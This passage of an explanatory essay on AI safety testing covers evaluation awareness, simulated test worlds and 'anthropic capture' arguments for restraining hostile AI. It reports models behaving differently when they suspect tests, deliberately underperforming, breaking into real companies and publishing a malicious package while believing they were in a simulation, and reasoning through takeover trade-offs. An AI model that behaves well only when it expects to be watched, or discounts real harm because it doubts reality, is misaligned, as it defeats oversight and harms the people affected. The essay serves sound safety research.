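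Consistency matters more as the AI sees more of the simulated world. A thousand facts form about 500,000 pairs, and any pair could contain a contradiction. If the AI sees ten times as many facts, the tester has about a hundred times as many chances to make a mistake. The facts in most pairs are unrelated, but a more capable AI notices connections that a less capable one misses. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial.

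The warning also applies to OpenAI's replays of real use, because an inconsistency in the simulated tool responses can show a model that it is being tested. The judge in the company's coding trial could not tell the simulated responses from real ones, but a better judge might.

Cannell's simbox relies instead on the AI's ignorance of computers. This probably protects a test better than extra scenery would, but a clever enough AI might still conclude that somebody had made its world. Descartes, for example, imagined a demon deceiving him about everything about three centuries before electronic computers existed. Ordinary language models already know too much about computers for this method to work on them.

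A test can still be useful if it fools only some AIs, just as visible security cameras still catch plenty of burglars. If an AI misbehaves in a test, its developer has usually learned something, whether or not the AI suspected it was being tested, so recognition mainly reduces the value of good results. This argument holds as long as dangerous AIs are careless. It will probably weaken quickly as AI improves, because an AI capable of taking over a country is presumably capable of checking whether it is in a test.

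The reply that testers need to fake only what the AI observes is also weaker, although keeping tasks short can partly compensate. Short tasks help testers find out whether an AI lies to a customer, but they don't help with tests that need a population, because an AI that runs a simulated country for ten years sees a great deal of it.

### How often AIs notice a test

Developers look for evaluation awareness by reading the reasoning an AI writes before it answers and counting how often it mentions a test. They also look inside the model for patterns of activity that accompany the idea of a test, which can appear even when the AI writes nothing about one.

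In September 2025, Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported that the model called out its evaluators or refused to answer about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier models had. In one case, it told an automated auditor that it suspected a test and would prefer honesty about what was happening.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that the same habit grew during the training of o3. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AIs for deception, studied a stretch of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This stretch came before any safety training and was meant only to make the model more capable. At various points, the researchers gave the model alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as its developers intend. One test gives it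 a chance to falsify a log to avoid a penalty.

The model's reasoning identified such a test as an alignment test 2% of the time at the start of training and 20.6% of the time by the end, although the training included no alignment tests. The rate stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not simply started labeling every test an alignment test.

A broader habit, which OpenAI calls metagaming, increased on both kinds of test. Metagaming is reasoning about graders, rewards or oversight that are not part of the task's story. In the log test, it became more common while the reasoning stayed about as long as before, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase.

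Another of these tests had two versions. In one, the researchers told the model that scoring above a certain threshold would block its release, which gave it a reason to do badly. In the other, they told it that scoring below the threshold would block its release. Awareness of the test increased during training only in the first version. If models think about tests mostly when something depends on the result, an AI that could take over a simulated country would think a lot about being tested.

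Newer measurements rely more on what happens inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes one from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews transcripts from automated audits of the model's behaviour, and a judge model scores each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test seems to have shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of its transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

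Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in the real world. It had already reported a significant rise in such remarks from Claude Sonnet 5. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being tested.

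The 13%, 20.6% and 43% figures count different things in different tests, so they can't be read as a trend. A model can also remark on tests more often without being better at recognising them. Mythos Preview commented on tests about 30% more often than Opus 4.6, but *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, attributes this mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them. The measured rates may also be too low. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

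### Noticing a test and acting differently

An AI can write that it is in a test and still act as it would have anyway, and it can also change its behaviour without writing anything about the test. cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

The simplest way to find out is to tell a model that it is in a test and see what changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports such a test, using a task that offers a tempting way to cheat. In one of two conditions, the instructions began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of AI agents' behaviour. The sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it, but Fable 5.2's rate dropped from 34% to 7%.

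This result comes from a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. If the result holds up, Fable 5.1 cheats even when there are signs that it is being watched, while the next version takes those signs into account.

Researchers can also try to remove the awareness by finding the internal pattern that accompanies the idea of a test and suppressing it while the model works. When Anthropic did this to Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour increased in some cases, though Transformer notes that the model was still at least as well behaved as its predecessors. Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, were similar, with modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, especially helping with misuse, and limited effects elsewhere. These models may behave slightly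 better when they think someone is checking. But noticing that a story sounds made up may also be part of how a model recognises swindlers, including real ones.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing tests with real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They gave six models a test of whether they respect warnings, then looked for comparable situations in anonymised records of real programming work. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

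All six models respected fewer warnings in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, so awareness did not simply improve their behaviour. This is probably because they often misjudged what the test was for. A warning in a file can look like an instruction planted by a hacker, which a well-behaved model should ignore. The models passed 61.3% of the time when they guessed correctly that the test was about warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting planted instructions.

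Hsu and Arnesen say that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so OpenAI thinks the test still helps to compare models. The test is less helpful for predicting how often a model will misbehave. A developer could correct for an AI that always behaved 20 points better in tests, but not for one whose behaviour depends on its latest guess about the examiners.

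Even when a model behaves better and talks less about tests, that isn't necessarily good news. In the log test, o3's metagaming fell from 54.9% near the end of capability training to 2.7% in the released model, and its misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to be honest for the right reasons or learned to stop mentioning the graders. In the test where a high score would block release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%.

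Awareness probably doesn't explain all the recent improvement, though. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weak sandbox (an enclosure meant to isolate a program). According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 21% of the scenarios, and Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%. Their awareness scores in the audits were almost the same, at 35% and 36%. Something other than awareness therefore seems to have made Opus 5.5 behave better, although this evidence is only suggestive because the audits and the sandbox are different tests.

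Tests of an AI's abilities have the same weakness as tests of its choices. Kumari reports that Anthropic thinks a model could do badly on purpose, either because a human told it to or to improve its chances of being released. In a simulated town, such an AI might run for mayor and deliberately lose.

### Taking the real world for a test

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Fortune (2026) noted that this was the second such disclosure in a month. The first was that OpenAI models had escaped an isolated test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

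Each model had to find a piece of secret information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. The instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so Claude could reach the internet without escaping. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that provided the environment, knew about the misconfiguration. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation instead of the fictional one.

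Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company had the same name as a real website, and when the model couldn't reach the fictional one, it attacked the real one. It obtained credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop in any of them. Twice it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

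Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake about its surroundings. It found instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist, so it published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, a public software registry. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from that company to get further into the company's systems.

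Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be a real and unacceptable attack if it were on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. It did not recognise the genuine authorities that vouch for secure connections, and it took the computers' 2026 date as proof that the scene was staged. A model's knowledge ends with its training data, so the real present can look wrong to it. When automatic scanners began to install the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters.

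In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then realised that the system was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that it was real, and stopped.

The newest of the three models was the one that stopped, which is encouraging, but Anthropic warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. It considers them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That view is convenient for Anthropic, though their own developer had given the models false information. Anthropic later raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents like these had made the company less certain.

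Mythos 5 shows that an AI can be capable enough to break into a company and still fail to recognise the real internet. This doesn't refute *If Anyone Builds It*, which is about much smarter AIs. But an AI doesn't have to be superhuman to do serious damage, and for some time there may be AIs that are dangerous in the real world and unsure whether they are in it.

False alarms could become common. Suppose an AI suspects a test in 70% of tests and in 10% of real situations that resemble them, both within the ranges that Hsu and Arnesen found. If there are 100 such real situations for every test, the chance that a suspicion is correct is

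0.7 / (0.7 + 100 × 0.1) ≈ 6.5%

or about one in 15. The more widely people use the AI, the more often its suspicions will be wrong.

A false alarm is dangerous if the AI thinks that simulated harm doesn't matter. Let q be the probability it gives to being in a simulation, H the harm its action would do in the real world, and G the value it places on finishing the task. An AI that cares about real harm will then go ahead if

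G > (1 − q) × H

At q = 0, the AI goes ahead only if the task is worth more than the harm. At q = 0.99, the harm counts for only a hundredth as much, so the AI might attack a company to complete a routine exercise.

Doubt about whether its world is real therefore gives a well-meaning AI of this kind a reason to be less careful, while anthropic capture depends on the same doubt making an ill-meaning AI more careful. A developer can't easily arrange for only ill-meaning AIs to have doubts, because the test is meant to find out whether the AI is well-meaning. Convincing simulations make the problem worse, since an AI that has often met staged emergencies has more reason to believe the next one is staged too.

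Anthropic thinks a simpler precaution, telling Claude clearly which systems it was allowed to attack, might have kept it off the internet altogether. Such a limit applies in both a simulation and reality, so the AI doesn't have to work out which it is in. Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, has a more general rule. As cheema quotes it, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is in a test, and act as if the consequences may be real. An AI that followed this rule would be safe to test even if it recognised every test. But the developer would still have to check that the AI follows the rule outside tests, and an AI that can tell tests from reality could follow it only when it expects to be checked.

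## Would doubt about being simulated restrain an AI?

An AI that wants to seize control but can't rule out that its world is simulated has to weigh what it would gain if the world is real against what it would lose if it isn't. Bostrom called this situation anthropic capture in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists it among the ways to limit what an AI can do, alongside boxing the AI in and keeping information from it. It fits oddly there, since the AI keeps all its abilities and holds back only because it expects whoever runs the simulation to reward good behaviour.

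### A promise made in advance

Rolf Nelson proposed a more deliberate version on his blog in 2007. People would promise that, if they ever built a friendly superhuman AI, it would simulate the hostile AIs they might have built instead. Each simulated AI would be in a world that looked real to it, with a chance to take over. The friendly AI would reward the ones that treated people well and shut down the others. A hostile AI in the real world would know about the promise, so it would have to consider that it might be simulated.

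Nelson gives an example in *AIXI, draft 0.21* (2007). Alice and Bob both offer to build a friendly AI. One would succeed and the other would build a hostile AI by mistake, but nobody knows which, so they toss a coin for the job. Suppose Alice is the competent one. Before the toss, she announces that if she wins, her friendly AI will build Bob's hostile AI in a simulated world where Bob seems to have won. The hostile AI then exists whoever wins, and it observes the same things in both cases.

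The hostile AI can take over and ignore people, which is worth 1 if Bob won and 0 if Alice won. Or it can take over but leave people a reasonable amount of freedom, which is worth 0.999 in either case. The second option is better if the AI assigns a probability of more than one in a thousand to Alice having won.

Nelson's hostile AI is an idealised design that explains its observations with computer programs and considers shorter programs more likely, with each extra bit halving a program's probability. Describing a world in which Alice won may take a few more bits, because the program has to locate an AI inside a simulation. The program can be about ten bits longer before the hostile AI stops cooperating, so Nelson has some room for error. But the hostile AI must also be able to predict what Alice's AI would do. It assumes that anything it can't compute will never bring it any reward, so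 it would not be deterred if Alice's AI were too clever to predict.

In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson noted that the philosopher Adam Elga had already made a similar argument about people. In a 2004 paper, Elga imagined that Dr. Evil's enemies have made an exact copy of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Dr. Evil can't tell whether he is the copy, so Elga concluded, with some discomfort, that a rational Dr. Evil should surrender. Nelson suspected that Elga himself would not have surrendered, and accepted that no human would fall for Nelson's own version of the argument, but thought an AI might.

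### Bostrom's simulation argument

An AI could suspect a simulation even if nobody had promised one, because of an argument that Bostrom published in 2003. White (2015), in *Simulation, self-extinction, and philosophy in the service of human civilization*, restates it as three claims, at least one of which must be true:

- Humanity will very probably die out before it can run detailed simulations of its ancestors.
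- Hardly any of the civilisations that could run many such simulations want to.
- We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

If the first two claims are false, most people with experiences like ours are simulated, because enough civilisations survive and run simulated histories. In 2011 Bostrom and Kulczycki patched the argument by adding the condition that civilisations that run simulations must not be too heavily outnumbered by those that don't.

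### What the AI stands to gain

Suppose the AI gains G by seizing control if its world is real, and g by behaving well. If its world is simulated, it gains r by behaving well and nothing by seizing control. Let p be the probability it gives to being in a simulation. Behaving well is the better choice when

(1 − p) × g + p × r > (1 − p) × G

which rearranges to

p / (1 − p) > (G − g) / r

With G = 1, g = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the right-hand side is 1.8, so the AI has to be more than 64% sure that it is in a simulation before it will behave well. If it gives up only 0.001 by behaving well, a probability above 0.2% is enough.

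An AI that "behaves well" by settling for a tenth of what it could have had has presumably given up control, while one that keeps 99.9% has taken over the world and merely left people alive. Slight doubt might therefore save people's lives under a hostile AI, but it would take much stronger doubt to stop the AI from ruling them.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) is the fullest recent version of the idea, and it mainly concerns the smaller concession, sparing people's lives. In its proposal, a civilisation that survives and settles much of the universe would simulate societies on the verge of building advanced AI. The simulators would give ten real planets to any AI that took over one of these societies but left the people alone, prevented other dangerous AIs, and modified itself so that it could never harm anyone on Earth. An AI that harmed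 people, or that tried to find out whether it was in a simulation before modifying itself, could expect at most a server to run on.

An AI that wants as many planets as possible gives up one planet by sparing Earth, and the reward for sparing it is ten planets. By the formula, the AI should cooperate if it thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is greater than 1 in 11.

The AI needs to doubt that its world is real only until it has modified itself. As it spreads through space, it will become more confident that the world is real, because simulators probably wouldn't build such a large one, but by then the modification will prevent it from harming people. A superhuman AI's skill at recognising reality is therefore less of a problem here than in a test that has to fool it for years. However, the AI would first need a reliable way to fix its own goals, which nobody has yet found, and it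 would have to look for one without making itself much smarter.

An AI that spares Earth may also lose more than one planet. A hostile AI could expand faster if it turned the whole Earth into a factory, and each year of delay puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that about one part in five billion of the reachable universe is lost this way each year. The loss could be as much as one part in a hundred million per year if aliens are expanding towards us. Matolcsi would raise the reward to cover it.

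The deal does little to protect people during the takeover. Matolcsi would deduct planets for each person the AI killed, but a few planets matter little to an AI that might win a universe by acting quickly. He thinks the AI would probably have no reason to bomb Papua New Guinea, but the deal would not stop it from bombing the United States if that helped it win.

An AI with modest aims might concede much more. If it only wants to survive, the rest of the universe is worth almost nothing to it. Matolcsi would guarantee such an AI's survival in a simulation if it handed power to a successor that shared human values. He would give it a 50% chance if it merely spared people, and at most 25% if it did not cooperate. Suppose that handing over power in the real world would reduce its chance of survival from 100% to 95%. Even if it had a 25% chance of surviving in a simulation without cooperating,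 it should hand over power if it thinks the chance that it is simulated is more than about 6%.

### A simulation nobody can run yet

Until someone can simulate a large population, an AI that seems to be dealing with one has good reason to think it is real. If the AI's makers have only enough chips to simulate a town, for example, a nation is probably real. *The Reverse Basilisk*, by Dunning K., argues that an AI released from one simulation can't know that it hasn't entered another, so it might do best to pretend to be well-meaning forever. But the AI could instead wait for evidence that its makers couldn't fake. One reply to the post suggests the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a public code-breaking challenge, because testers would have to factor the number before they could put the answer into a simulated world.

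The simulators don't have to be the AI's makers, though. A civilisation in the year 3000 could simulate 2027, including its chips and all the evidence that nobody can yet simulate a nation. That evidence shows how much computing power exists in the world the AI sees, but the world running the simulation may have a different amount and a different date. Bostrom estimates that a planet-sized computer could simulate all of human history in a fraction of a second, so a sufficiently advanced civilisation would need very little of its computing power to do this.

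White discusses an objection from the philosopher Jonathan Birch that applies here. The reason to expect powerful computers in the year 3000 comes from physics, and an AI that doubts everything it sees should doubt its physics textbooks too. White answers that we have little evidence of simulators who want to deceive anyone, since scientists usually run simulations for other purposes. That answer doesn't help here, because the simulators that Nelson and Matolcsi have in mind would deceive the AI deliberately. But an AI that can't trust its physics also has trouble being 99.8% sure that its world is real. It would need to be that sure to safely ignore the chance that it is simulated when sparing people means giving up only 0.001.

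### Who survives to run it

If an early advanced AI destroys its civilisation, nobody from that civilisation will be left to run simulations later. The effect on p depends on how often this happens.

Let w be the share of civilisations like ours in which people keep control of AI and go on to run these simulations, and assume that hostile AIs take over all the others. If each surviving civilisation simulates n takeovers, then

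p / (1 − p) = w × n / (1 − w)

If 10 of 100 civilisations survive and each survivor runs 100 simulations, there are 90 real takeovers and 1,000 simulated ones. An AI that can't tell them apart should be 92% sure it is in a simulation. If only one civilisation survives, there are 99 real takeovers and 100 simulated ones, so the AI's confidence should fall to about 50%.

Surviving civilisations could make up for their small number by running more simulations, but they have to pay the AIs that cooperate. Putting this value of p into the decision formula gives

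n × r > (G − g) × (1 − w) / w

The left-hand side is the total number of planets that each surviving civilisation gives away. An AI that wants as many planets as possible would be equally satisfied with an offer of ten planets in each of 100 simulations or one planet in each of 1,000. The table shows the total that each surviving civilisation must exceed to get hostile AIs elsewhere to give up one planet each.

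| Share of civilisations that survive | Total payment needed from each |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 planet |
| 10% | 9 planets |
| 1% | 99 planets |
| 1 in 2^75 | About 4 × 10^22 planets |

The last row comes from an objection by Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It*, which Matolcsi quotes. Soares suggests that success might require humanity to win 75 coin-tosses from its present position. In that case, the survivors would struggle to buy back even one star for everyone else. He adds that a person who gives humanity a 20% chance need not believe that 20% of civilisations in our position succeed. The outcome may already be almost settled, and the 20% may only reflect that person's ignorance of it.

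Matolcsi replies that the survivors don't have to start from our present position. They could have diverged from us 200 years ago and still be similar enough to make the same kind of promise. He also suggests that simulators could tamper with a simulated AI's reasoning so that it underestimates w. An AI in the real world that calculated a tiny w would then have to wonder whether someone had tampered with the calculation.

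The same formula shows why this kind of trade can't get much more than mercy from an AI that wants the whole universe. If half of all civilisations survive, persuading such an AI to give up nine tenths of its universe would require each survivor to give up nine tenths of its own.

Estimates of w are mostly guesswork. If large simulations with conscious minds become feasible, Saad thinks there is about a 15% chance that nobody will run them on a large scale because AIs will have taken control and chosen not to. Saad's figure does not cover an AI taking control before such simulations are feasible, which could happen if human-level AI arrives years earlier. White thinks that a civilisation like ours probably needs large, realistic social simulations to avoid destroying itself. If he is right, civilisations that develop advanced AI before they have such simulations are less likely to survive.

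### What unknown simulators might want

Even an AI that is almost certain it is in a simulation may not know what its simulators reward. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that the AI would have no particular reason to think the simulators cared how it treated people, and compares the idea to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued for believing in God because the possible reward was infinite, but a different god might punish the same belief. Likewise, an alien running the simulation might be upset if the AI did not kill everyone.

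To include this in the calculation, let a be the share of simulators who reward sparing people and b the share who reward seizing control, with the same reward r. The condition becomes

p / (1 − p) > (G − g) / ((a − b) × r)

If a equals b, no amount of doubt will restrain the AI. If a is 10% and b is 5%, p must be above about 4%, up from 0.2%, to restrain an AI that would lose only 0.001 by sparing people. It must be above 97% to restrain an AI that would lose 0.9 by giving up control.

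Matolcsi thinks a is clearly larger than b. Anyone who simulates Earth just as it builds advanced AI is quite likely to descend from people like us, and human descendants have at least as much reason to run the simulation as hostile AIs do. But an AI can be wrong about what its simulators want. When Mythos 5 attacked real systems in July 2026, it thought it was in an exercise that called for the attack, so b was larger than a for that model.

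A hostile AI could also try to increase b itself. Nelson considered an AI that plans to take over, then simulate many copies of its younger self and reward each for doing the same. If it expects to carry out the plan, it should think it is probably one of the copies, so taking over looks safe. But once it has won, it knows it is the original and has no reason to make the copies. Nelson suggested that the AI could solve this by handing the task to a separate machine built to finish it regardless. He later marked this analysis as out of date but kept copying on his list of things that could go wrong.

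People who promise to simulate hostile AIs have the same problem. By the time they can keep the promise, they are already safe, and rewarding simulated AIs will not make them safer, so a hostile AI may not believe them. Matolcsi admits that the trade is bad for anyone who wants only to maximise the total good in the universe, because survivors may give up several planets to save one they will never see. But he thinks a small minority could provide the resources from their own share, and says he would contribute.

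He published his promise partly so that AIs would read it and take it as evidence that others would make similar promises. The essay *Message to Any Future AI* also builds on Nelson's proposal and argues that an AI reading it is probably in a test with several layers. Such messages take almost no effort to write, so they are weak evidence that anybody will keep such a promise centuries later.

One commenter on *The Reverse Basilisk* doubts that advanced simulators would run such simulations at all, arguing that anyone clever enough to fool a superhuman AI could learn its values by studying its code without running it. That would be a good reason not to expect a test, but studying the code might be harder than building the simulation. The objection is weaker against Nelson and Matolcsi, whose simulators run the simulation to keep a promise and don't need to learn anything from it.

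The AI must also care about what the simulators offer. Nelson's list of AIs that his strategy might not restrain includes those whose goals concern only things outside any simulation, those that refuse on principle to respond to rewards or threats, and those that assume their world is real. An AI might also destroy the world before considering whether it is simulated. Nelson thought the strategy would need a lot of luck, but that the stakes might make it worth trying.

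Matolcsi is more optimistic. He guesses that an AI too stubborn to consider simulations would not be capable of a complicated takeover. That is doubtful because, as he acknowledges, some people are very shrewd in politics but would never take an argument about simulations seriously. Other AIs might want something that decent simulators would refuse to provide, such as planets full of suffering, and so would have nothing to gain by cooperating.

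### Training an AI to believe it

Under anthropic capture, the AI has to work out who might be simulating it and what they want. In *A testable framework for AI alignment*, Habdank (2026) proposes training the AI to believe a particular answer, which he calls Simulation Theology. In this belief system, a creator is running our universe to prepare humanity for work in the world outside, much as engineers train robots in simulations before giving them bodies. An AI that harms people makes the simulation less useful to the creator, who might then intervene or switch everything off, including the AI.

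Habdank adds details to close loopholes. The AI can't take humanity's place, because the creator has no use for minds like its own. It can't keep people alive in identical, comfortable cells, because the training requires them to make free choices and live varied lives. It also doesn't know exactly what the creator measures, so it can't aim for a good score while neglecting everything else. In the formula, Habdank wants the AI to have a p near 1 and to believe that a is far larger than b. This would at least avoid the mistake Mythos 5 made, because this creator punishes harming simulated people.

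The idea comes from research suggesting that people with psychopathic traits behave better if they believe a god is always watching. Habdank concedes that the effect varies between groups of people and may not apply to machines.

Habdank presents Simulation Theology as a testable hypothesis, but his preprint reports no experiments. He proposes first training existing models on scenarios based on the theology and measuring how honest they are. Researchers would then look inside the models for signs of the belief, add the theology to the written principles used in training, and eventually include it in a model's original training data. He would consider the approach successful if the models deceived people less than models trained by current methods.

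The closest evidence is probably the small experiment in which Fable 5.2 cheated much less often when told it was in a benchmark. But the model had good reason to believe this, since AIs often are. An AI has much less reason to believe that the universe exists to train humanity, and a superhuman AI would have plenty of time to look for evidence. Habdank acknowledges that an AI might reject the theology in favour of a simpler explanation, or only pretend to accept it.

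If training an AI in Simulation Theology worked, it would also make the AI harder to test. Cannell wanted to keep divine judgement out of his simulated villages because a villager who expects it has a selfish reason to be kind. An AI trained in Simulation Theology would always have such a reason. Its developers could watch it treat people well for years and still not know how it would act if it stopped believing it was being judged.
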